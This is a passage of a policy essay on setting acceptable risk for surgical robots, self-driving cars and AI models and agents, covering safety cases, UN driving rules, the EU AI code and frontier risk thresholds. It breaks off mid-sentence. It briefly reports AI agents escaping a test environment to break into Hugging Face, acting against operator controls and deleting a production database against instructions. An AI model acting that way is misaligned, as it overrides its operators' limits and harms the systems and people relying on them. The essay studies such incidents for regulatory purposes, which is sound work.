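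If the FDA had refused the new indication, surgeons could still have performed these operations off-label, but Intuitive could not have promoted them, and there would still have been a reason to finish the trial. The petitioners predicted that clearance would weaken that reason, and they appear to have been right. According to the American Society of Breast Surgeons, the trial stopped before reaching its planned enrolment because the FDA had cleared the robot. Patients would have lost little if the FDA had waited, because they could still have had open surgery or joined the trial.

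The FDA opened the petition's docket for comments on 19 February 2026, and congress.wiki's *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026) lists it as open. In March the campaigners filed another *Citizen Petition* (2026), asking the agency to investigate how Mayo Clinic was promoting and using the operation. By October, the Robotic NSM Adoption Observatory's *Robotic Nipple-Sparing Mastectomy Adoption Tracker* (2026) listed 13 hospitals and practices, six of them with confirmed operations.

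### Can equivalence justify a new use?

By law, the FDA can clear a new indication through 510(k) only if it falls within the predicate's intended use. Whether mastectomy does for the da Vinci SP depends on how broadly that use is described. It is one more example if the use is helping a surgeon control instruments, but a new use if the device is meant to treat particular diseases in particular organs. Under FDA guidance from 1998, reviewers consider, among other things, whether the specific use adds risk, whether the same measures of success apply, and whether the device is more of a tool or a treatment. Reviewers can easily disagree about the answers. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes plans for new guidance on this question and on when a 510(k) needs clinical data.

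Much of the evidence about a robot carries over from one operation to the next. Intuitive had already shown that the da Vinci SP was sterile, electrically safe and mechanically reliable when the FDA cleared it for urological, throat, chest and colorectal surgery, so repeating those tests for breast surgery would have wasted money. But whether breast cancer returns depends on how much tissue the surgeon leaves behind when working through a small incision, and nobody can learn that from prostate or colon operations.

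Repeated comparisons can also gradually lower safety standards. If each new device were 10% riskier than its predicate and nobody noticed, the fifth new device would be 61% riskier than the original. French transport regulators guard against this by requiring a proven reference system, but a 510(k) applicant may choose a predicate that has only just reached the market.

Equivalence is a sound basis for allowing a new use when the earlier evidence could have revealed the harms that matter. This is not the case for mastectomy, because its most serious possible harm is specific to the operation and takes years to appear. The short trial comparing robotic with open surgery filled only part of this gap in the evidence.

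The FDA could have cleared the new indication with conditions, as it had already done with MIRA. It could have required a label stating that nobody had evaluated cancer outcomes, and a study large enough to measure them, but it ordered no such study in its clearance letter for mastectomy. Intuitive's da Vinci X and Xi had also carried a precaution that the FDA had not reviewed outcomes of cancer treatment, and the agency let the company revise it for prostate removal after researchers had analysed long-term survival in real patients. MIRA, a new robot that frees the colon, thus had to meet stricter conditions than an established robot that the FDA had just cleared for a new cancer operation.

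## Safety cases and monitoring after approval

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator can ask the manufacturer for one when it can neither measure a death rate before launch nor list every dangerous scenario. It can then look for flaws in the argument and check it against what happens on the road. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

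### A safety case for a driverless taxi

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the taxi notices pedestrians in time to stop". Evidence is a test result or record, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A very short case for an invented taxi might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
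|---|---|---|
| The taxi poses no unreasonable risk on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h | The four claims below cover every way it could hurt someone | Analysis of hazards |
| It notices pedestrians in time to stop | It needs 20 metres to stop and detects people at 60 | 10,000 recorded encounters without a miss |
| It responds safely to other traffic | The test scenarios represent what happens on these streets | Simulations, with a sample repeated on a track |
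| It stops safely if a part fails | A second computer can steer and brake | Tests with sensors and brakes disabled |
| The company will catch faults it has missed | Staff review every crash and near miss within a day | Audit of past reviews |

The arguments in a safety case are more likely to fail than the evidence. If a self-driving taxi detects all 10,000 pedestrians it encounters in testing, it probably misses fewer than three in 10,000, by the rule of three. But if only 40 of them were wearing dark clothes at night, the taxi could be missing 7% of pedestrians dressed that way in the dark. The safety claim would then be false even though every test result was correct, because the argument treated all pedestrians as alike.

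The argument in the first row, that the other claims cover every way the taxi could hurt someone, is the step most likely to fail. No test can show that a list of dangers is complete. This one omits, for instance, passengers opening a door into a cyclist's path and someone hacking the taxi.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) notes that a manufacturer can simply list its tests and results when a legal requirement supplies a measure and a pass mark, but needs a convincing argument backed by numbers when the requirement supplies neither.

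### Two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules built around the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains their legal differences. UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, which will probably include the EU members, Japan and South Korea. These countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group including the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into law. Both cover any system that performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, even if it sometimes asks a person to take over.

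Regulation 185 will enter into force on about 30 January 2027, six months after the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027 for the new rules, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a start date roughly a month away. The Global Technical Regulation needed only the June vote to become an official template, but it has no force in countries that have not adopted it.

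The technical requirements are much the same in both:

| Part | What the manufacturer must do | What the authority or assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Follow set procedures for safety from development until the vehicles leave service | Checks the procedures, with the help of regular internal and independent audits |
| Test environments | Combine simulation, track tests and public roads, and show that the simulator is credible | Judges whether the tests are suitable and can ask for more |
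| Safety case | Show that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Reviews the claims, arguments and evidence |
| Confirmatory tests | Explain any crash during testing | Runs its own tests of the manufacturer's claims |
| In-service monitoring | Record data, investigate incidents and report them | Checks whether the safety case still holds |

The safety management system matters because the software keeps changing after approval. An authority cannot repeat its whole assessment for every update, so it also has to judge whether it can trust the company to test updates properly.

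Confirmatory tests let the authority check the parts of the safety case that look weak. Guidance proposed by the European Commission would let assessors choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and test the car inside its operational design domain, at the edge or beyond it. SAE, an engineering standards body, has proposed that manufacturers find the root cause of any crash during testing. If the manufacturer's system helped cause the crash, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises both proposals.

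Monitoring works only if a vehicle detects incidents. Carmakers and their suppliers warned the drafting group that several of the usual triggers for recording data do not reliably detect crashes in heavy vehicles. A 20-tonne truck that hits a cyclist at 50 km/h slows by only about 0.25 km/h, far less than in ordinary braking.

### Why there are few pass marks

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told UNECE's forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Global Technical Regulation includes some blunt requirements, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical limits on performance, as the law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

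The same rules have to cover a car that drives itself only on motorways, a robotaxi and a city bus, so a single pass mark would be too easy for some or impossible for others. A fixed test is also designed around the technology its writers had in mind, and may not suit other designs. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (on EUR-Lex) already added manufacturers' documentation to its performance requirements and tests, citing the complexity of these systems.

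A regulator can require a safety case and also set pass marks. China, which helped lead work on the UN's Global Technical Regulation, has written a stricter national standard that adds uniform test scenarios to the regulation's mix of simulation, track and road tests (Beijing Daily, *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批*, 2026). The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). This combination seems better than a safety case alone. Cars often cut in on motorways, and a vehicle's response is easy to measure, so a regulator loses little by setting a minimum for it and leaving the safety case to cover the rest.

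### What the guidance adds

A separate guidance document explains the UN requirements with examples but adds no new duties. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets the legal text beside an explanation. The guidance also includes templates and thresholds for the incidents that manufacturers must report.

Some of the proposed revisions make the requirements more concrete. Under one, manufacturers would have to judge their coverage of possible situations by several measures together, including the operating environment, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, because no single measure is enough. Under another, the people who try out a system should not all be engineers. Other revisions remove detail. The European Commission removed references to the number of users, and to statistical methods for choosing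 that number, from its explanation of what counts as "sufficient" testing of a system's fallback response.

The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). That is about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect, so the first authorities to receive applications may have to work from a draft.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

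Under Regulation 185, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. American manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard yet covers automated driving. A company therefore does not have to show NHTSA a safety case before putting a robotaxi on the road if the vehicle has ordinary seats, brakes and a steering wheel, although states such as California require permits.

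The United States would have trouble copying the UN rules because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and "no unreasonable risk" is neither. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not adopt the UN text, though the text may influence American regulators. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that decides it cannot adopt a global regulation must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, and will take comments until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

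Approval before sale has its own weakness when countries recognise one another's approvals, because a manufacturer can apply to whichever country it expects to be the least demanding. When Switzerland asked whether a clause on authorities' powers applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle, Britain replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. The choice of authority matters more with a safety case than with a braking test, because two authorities can read the same argument and disagree.

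American companies writing a safety case can follow UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who argues against early deployment, led the drafting. The standard lists common mistakes to avoid and topics that a safety case must address, from sensors and maintenance to the behaviour of passengers. A developer may argue that a topic does not apply to its vehicle, but may not ignore it. The list helps with the hardest step in the taxi's case because it draws on other people's failures, so it will include dangers that one company's engineers forgot.

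UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case. It also requires "safety performance indicators", measurements that show whether each claim in the safety case remains true once the vehicle is in use. It does not set an acceptable level of risk or a driving test.

### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

Because NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, it depends on finding faults afterwards. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at the time or shortly before. They must report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian, within five days, and lesser ones monthly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, notes that these requirements push companies to keep good logs and review incidents quickly. In 2026, NHTSA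 asked to renew the reporting system for three years with lighter requirements, focused on the information most critical to safety.

If reports or complaints suggest a defect, NHTSA can open an investigation, demand data and order a recall. Most recalls are formally voluntary, meaning that NHTSA did not order them, but a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must still report it within five working days and fix it free of charge. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company sends to the whole fleet. Recalled ordinary cars have to go to a garage, and many owners never take them.

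Waymo's recall over school buses shows how quickly a company can change its software after a problem appears on the road. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. On 22 September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo had updated its software by 17 November, eight weeks after the Atlanta incident, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles.

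The update did not fully solve the problem. Austin's schools reported further illegal passes after it, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. A recall can therefore be completed, with the new software in every car, without fixing the fault.

The situation was foreseeable, since school buses stop on American streets every school day. Crash reports would not have revealed the fault, because the cars had not hit anyone. The evidence came from a bystander and from cameras on Austin's buses. The UN rules go beyond crash reports by requiring manufacturers to monitor their systems and investigate safety-relevant incidents, but how many near misses reach an authority will depend on the reporting thresholds.

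### Can a manufacturer argue its own case?

The most obvious objection to safety cases is that the company with the most to gain writes them. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found the case riddled with errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record. The people who wrote the case were trying to document that the aircraft was safe rather than find out whether it was.

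Supporters of safety cases cite independent audits of the manufacturer's work as a safeguard, but these can fail. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not done its job properly. Auditors may also check only paperwork. One proposal for the UN guidance would replace an expectation that companies actively develop their staff's competence with a check that training plans exist. Confirmatory tests are a better safeguard because the authority can choose a claim and test it directly.

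Penalties for false statements deter lying, but they don't prevent most bad safety cases, because the people who write them usually believe what they wrote. In its report to NHTSA on the 2023 San Francisco crash, Cruise left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 the company admitted the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, with longer sentences if someone dies or is seriously injured.

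Assessors may also lack the skill to find the errors. The qualifications of authorities and testing bodies remain an open issue in UNECE's wider discussions of virtual testing (GlobalAutoRegs). Assessment will get harder with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to steering. Japan has warned UNECE's experts that such systems make it difficult to trace a car's decisions or find the cause of a crash. The taxi's safety case relied on testing separately whether the car noticed pedestrians. An end-to-end system may have no separate part to test, so its manufacturer would have to argue from the behaviour of the whole car, which takes far more driving. UNECE has set up a workshop where authorities can compare their experience until November 2028, but an authority deciding on an application next spring will have little of that experience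 to draw on.

The remaining objection is that "unreasonable risk" is left to the assessor's judgment. SAE has proposed guidance that would base it on how often a fault occurs and how severe the results are, but the guidance sets no limit on frequency. Britain has also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 come with no instructions for assessing them. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

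Judgement is less of a problem if data from the road can prove it wrong. An authority that cannot set a numerical limit itself can still require the manufacturer to commit to one. Suppose the manufacturer claims in its safety case that the taxi misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000, and monitoring finds five misses in the next 10,000 encounters. A taxi that just met the claim would miss five or more in only about one in 270 samples of that size, so the authority would have good grounds to suspend approval. If the manufacturer had claimed only that the taxi "reliably" notices pedestrians, it could argue that five misses were consistent with the claim.

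Regulators would prefer to learn that a safety claim is false before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near misses. The best of those reported was the distance to the vehicle ahead. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, this measure would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time. An indicator that accurate would typically have to flag about a fifth of normal driving to catch 80% of crashes. It could show that a fleet was becoming more dangerous, but most of the moments it flagged would be harmless.

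Most of this data comes from the manufacturer, which also decides how its cars record events. Regulators therefore need some evidence that the manufacturer does not control, such as police records, insurance claims or the cameras on Austin's school buses.

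## How acceptable risk is now set for general-purpose AI

Governments set limits on risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. American nuclear operators, for example, must keep the chance of a large release of radioactivity below one in a million per reactor-year, and food producers must keep pesticide residues below a legal maximum. Behrens and Özcan found that developers of advanced AI mostly govern themselves, and that their rules tend to define both the danger and the response to it loosely. Governments have since become more involved. The EU began enforcing its rules for the most capable models in August 2026, and the US government now asks to examine some models before release. But neither has published a figure for how much harm it would tolerate.

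### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. A company might set one at the point where a model can break into a well-defended corporate network without help. A risk threshold is a stated likelihood and severity of harm above which a company may not develop or deploy an AI system. A regulator might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance that criminals black out a city by more than one percentage point.

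*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate. A company that has said in advance how much harm it will accept is less able to rationalize a release later. It can also compare spending on different dangers and change its safeguards when better ones appear. But estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty.

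An invented example shows how a capability threshold can be derived from a risk threshold. Suppose 20 criminal groups a year try to black out a city, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one blackout is then about 2% a year. If the regulator allows a model to raise this to 3%, each group's chance may rise to 0.15%. Experts can then judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to help the groups that much, and those tasks become the capability threshold.

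The number of groups is the weak point in this estimate, because testers can measure how well a model hacks but can only guess how many people will try to misuse it. If there are really 200 groups, the same model, with identical test results, raises the yearly chance of a blackout from 18% to 26%.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Neither kind should determine the decision alone. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could be used more directly. Koessler and colleagues also discuss compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of calculation used in training. These are easy to measure but are a poor guide to danger, so they are useful only for identifying models that need a closer look.

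Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, go further and tie each level of ability to a required level of protection. They call the measure of ability a key risk indicator and the measure of protection a key control indicator. In the blackout example, a model that raised a group's chance of success to 0.6% would be within the limit only if safeguards kept it from 90% of groups. A model that raised the chance to 2.6% would need safeguards that kept it from 98% of groups. A developer that cannot reach the required level would have to pause development.

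As an example of a risk limit, Campos and colleagues suggest "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They contrast the lack of such limits in AI with American aviation, where the FAA allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. The 10% limit would be very lenient if it applied to each company separately. If ten developers each just met it, and their risks were independent, there would be a 65% chance every year that at least one of their models enabled such an attack. Whoever sets a limit on AI risk therefore has to state whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry.

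Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from biological weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, summarise the proposal and recommend leaving a margin of safety below each threshold. They cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. A company might refuse to release a model that can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and leave a margin by acting at 35%. A model that completes 15% by itself would seem well below both levels, but a team of copies would complete about 65% if the same multiple held.

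### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models behind them. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risk until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and in most cases the provider makes the judgement. Providers must reduce risks in the same order as makers of medical devices, starting with the design.

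This requirement is not yet in force. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), lawmakers have postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

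The rules for general-purpose models are further along. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, as well as threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office can demand documents, test models, fine companies and order them to withdraw a model, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

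Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security, which appears in English in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable:

1. It identifies the serious risks and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm.
2. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
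3. It defines risk tiers that it can measure, based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
4. It adds a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may get around the safeguards.
5. It goes ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.
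6. It sends the AI Office its reasons for going ahead, including the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

The company therefore sets the limit on acceptable risk, mainly in terms of capability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company must at least do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the limit just before a launch. Signatories must also send the AI Office each update of their framework within five business days. But two companies could follow the code and still set very different limits, just as two makers of surgical robots can under ISO 14971.

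Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, said that the code had largely improved on his group's framework. But the code is less strict about numbers than the framework. A company may describe a risk as "moderate", or as unlikely but high in impact, without giving a probability, and an outsider could rarely prove such an estimate wrong.

The code's test of acceptability does not explicitly include usefulness. A recital about safeguards does, encouraging companies to block help with biological weapons without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine. Read literally, the code would not let a company excuse an unacceptable risk by pointing to the diseases its model might help cure. In practice, the company could allow for those benefits when choosing the tiers.

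Following the code does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. Only harmonised standards do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The chapter also covers only models, not the complete systems that other firms build from them. Signatories must consider the software and computing power that others can be expected to add, but a model's developer cannot foresee every tool that a customer will connect to an agent.

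### The United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The government therefore sets a capability threshold for a single kind of risk, but crossing it does not bar a model from release. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

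The White House considered the models' usefulness when it wrote the order. It had planned a 90-day window but cut it after officials worried about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use these models where appropriate, because a model that finds security flaws can help defenders fix them.

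The government soon went beyond voluntary access. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that a scheme is not really voluntary once companies have seen what happens to those that displease the government. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but its stronger complaint is that outsiders cannot tell whether it was, because the government has published no standard that the model failed.

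The White House finalised the framework for voluntary testing in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Around the start of November, it refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It is still unclear which models the framework covers, Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*. The NSA appears to have broad ambitions, based on DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

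Tests should be kept secret for good reason, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn which skills matter, but the threshold can still be public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they face a review. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead evaluation. The centre now only supports the intelligence and cyber-defence agencies.

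War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each sudden pause in access to American models pushes businesses and governments towards cheaper Chinese ones. If so, withholding a model may reduce risk less than it seems to, because some users will switch to a model that no American agency has examined.

### Guidance written for agents

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The document uses "super intelligence" where most people would say "AI". The practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, stopping anything they should not be doing, strengthening containment before the agents resume, and notifying the government.

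The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident can therefore occur without harming anyone. The European drone rules cap how often an operator may lose control of a drone, even when no one is harmed. The ten practices include no such cap, so a company could follow all of them and still have an incident every week.

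NIST is also working on agents' identity, authentication and authorisation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series on the subject. In November the institute published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, which is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026). Developers can use this kind of work to reduce risk, but they still decide for themselves when they have reduced it enough.

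Singapore's government comes closer to setting operating limits in its voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026. It advises organisations to choose suitable tasks for agents, restrict their tools and data, and require human approval at important points. The organisation that deploys the agent decides which risks are worth taking. This makes some sense because the deployer knows whether the agent will draft emails or pay invoices, but the people affected by a wrong payment have no say in the decision.

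### What companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced them. The agreement let each company choose whether to base them on capabilities, estimates of risk or something else, and most chose capabilities. These were the main rules in three of the companies' frameworks in 2025:

| Company | What triggered extra safeguards | What stopped a release | Tolerable probability of harm |
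|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, or Anthropic could not rule this out | Required safeguards not in place | None stated |
| Google | The model reached a "critical capability level", such as cutting the cost of a major cyberattack tenfold; a lower alert threshold gave early warning | No adequate case that safeguards had reduced the risk | None stated |
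| OpenAI | "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, or "critical" capability, which could open new ones | Safeguards that did not sufficiently minimise the risk; at the critical level, these also had to be in place during development | None stated |

OpenAI came closest to setting a risk threshold. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be for the company to hold a model back. The cutoff could be one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

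The frameworks did change company behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections against misuse and theft when it released Claude Opus 4. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its alert threshold for cyberattacks and that it had sped up work on safeguards. Both companies still released their models, so these cases show that a threshold can prompt safeguards, but not that it can stop a launch.

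Companies can also change their own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors carried on. That may be true, but the limit then depended on what competitors did as well as on the danger, whereas an aircraft maker cannot relax the FAA's limit because a competitor has ignored it.

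### Should companies set their own limits?

Newman and colleagues object that the companies' risks affect everyone. They call it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to set its threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to set them through democratic processes.

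The usual reply is that regulators lack the data. Companies run the tests, see how customers use their models and know what they are about to build. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter said in 2025 that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and that it was nobody's job to follow frontier developments. They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

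This argument is a good reason not to let regulators write detailed capability thresholds by themselves. But it gives little support to letting companies decide how much harm is tolerable, because they have no special knowledge of what the public will accept. To decide what risk the people of Canvey Island should bear, British ministers needed an estimate of the risk and the authority to make the decision, but they did not need to know how to run a refinery.

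The lack of data is also partly a choice. EU regulators can now require documents and test models themselves, and they receive safety reports from competing companies that do not see each other's reports. The NSA has written its own tests. A regulator could therefore set a provisional limit on harm, let each company work out which capabilities would breach it, and check the company's analysis.

It is harder to say whether anyone can estimate an agent's risk well enough to enforce such a number. Even if nobody can, companies would have to defend their thresholds against the same standard if a limit were published. Currently, a company that raises its threshold has to explain the change to the AI Office, but it does not have to show that anyone else agreed to accept the extra risk.

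## Whether numerical targets and human benchmarks suit AI agents

Drone regulators can set a numerical target because they can count flight hours, estimate how many people a crash would kill and compare the result with crewed aviation. Nobody can yet do this for AI agents in general, but a company may be able to do it for an agent with one narrow job.

### Six conditions for a numerical target

To set a numerical target, a regulator needs a countable unit of use and a measurable harm with some upper limit. It also needs an existing rate of harm that society tolerates, or the target is arbitrary. Failures have to be fairly independent, because a good average can hide the risk that every machine fails on the same day. The system has to stay the same between testing and use, or the test results describe a different system. The harm also has to come from accidents rather than attacks, because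 attackers look for the cases that testers missed.

| Condition | Drone | Self-driving car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable use | Flight hours | Hours or miles | Tasks, if they are alike |
| Measurable, limited harm | Deaths within the crash area | Deaths and injuries, usually few per crash | Anything from a wrong address to a catastrophe |
| Tolerated rate | Crewed aviation | Human driving | Human error in some jobs; nothing for new uses |
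| Independent failures | Mostly | Mostly, apart from software faults and blackouts | Doubtful, since copies share their flaws |
| Same system in use | Mostly | Until the next software update | Models, instructions and tools change often |
| No attacker | Assumed | Mostly | Often false |

The methods for setting acceptable risk for drones and cars have some gaps. For example, EASA left cyberattacks out of its drone method. Whether numerical targets and human benchmarks suit an AI agent depends mostly on the job it does.

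### An agent that edits customer records

Suppose a company uses an agent to change addresses and issue refunds, and will tolerate losses of $5,000 per 100,000 tasks. If a typical error costs $50 to fix, the agent may make 100 errors in 100,000 tasks, or one in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 tasks without an error would show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit. At two minutes a task, a person could check them all in 100 hours.

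The checker has to notice the errors, though. A customer will complain about a missing refund but perhaps not about an excessive one. Reliability engineers use the term "hidden failure" for a fault that does not show up in normal operation, such as a flat spare tyre. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, explains the idea. If the checker misses half the errors, the company needs 6,000 apparently clean tasks.

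*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 26 simulated customer service tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Each model attempted every task five times, for 130 runs in total. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, although the newest models broke the rules much less often. An agent with a perfect record over 130 runs could still make errors in 2.3% of tasks, 23 times the company's limit, so the company would have to run a much larger test of its own. That test should also vary the wording of requests, because many of the models did worse when requests were reworded.

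Rare, expensive errors are harder to deal with. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software maker Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. If losing the customer database would cost $5 million, one deletion in 100 million tasks would use up the company's whole allowance. Showing that deletions were that rare would take 300 million tasks without one. The company would do better to keep backups and let the agent change only one record at a time. A limit of one error in 1,000 makes sense only once the company has capped what a single error can cost.

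Errors can also come in batches. If a software update reverses the order of day and month, the agent might corrupt every date of birth it handles that night, even though it passed its 3,000 test tasks the week before. And some customers will try to trick it into paying refunds. If the company caps refunds and repeats the test after every change, the records agent meets the six conditions about as well as a drone does.

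### An agent that could help with a mass-casualty attack

None of the six conditions holds for an agent that could help someone start an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from individuals and very small groups. The model starts with the number of people who could make a virus without being stopped, and multiplies it by the share who would try, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic and the likely deaths. The ranges in brackets have a 90% chance of containing the true value, in Righetti's judgement:

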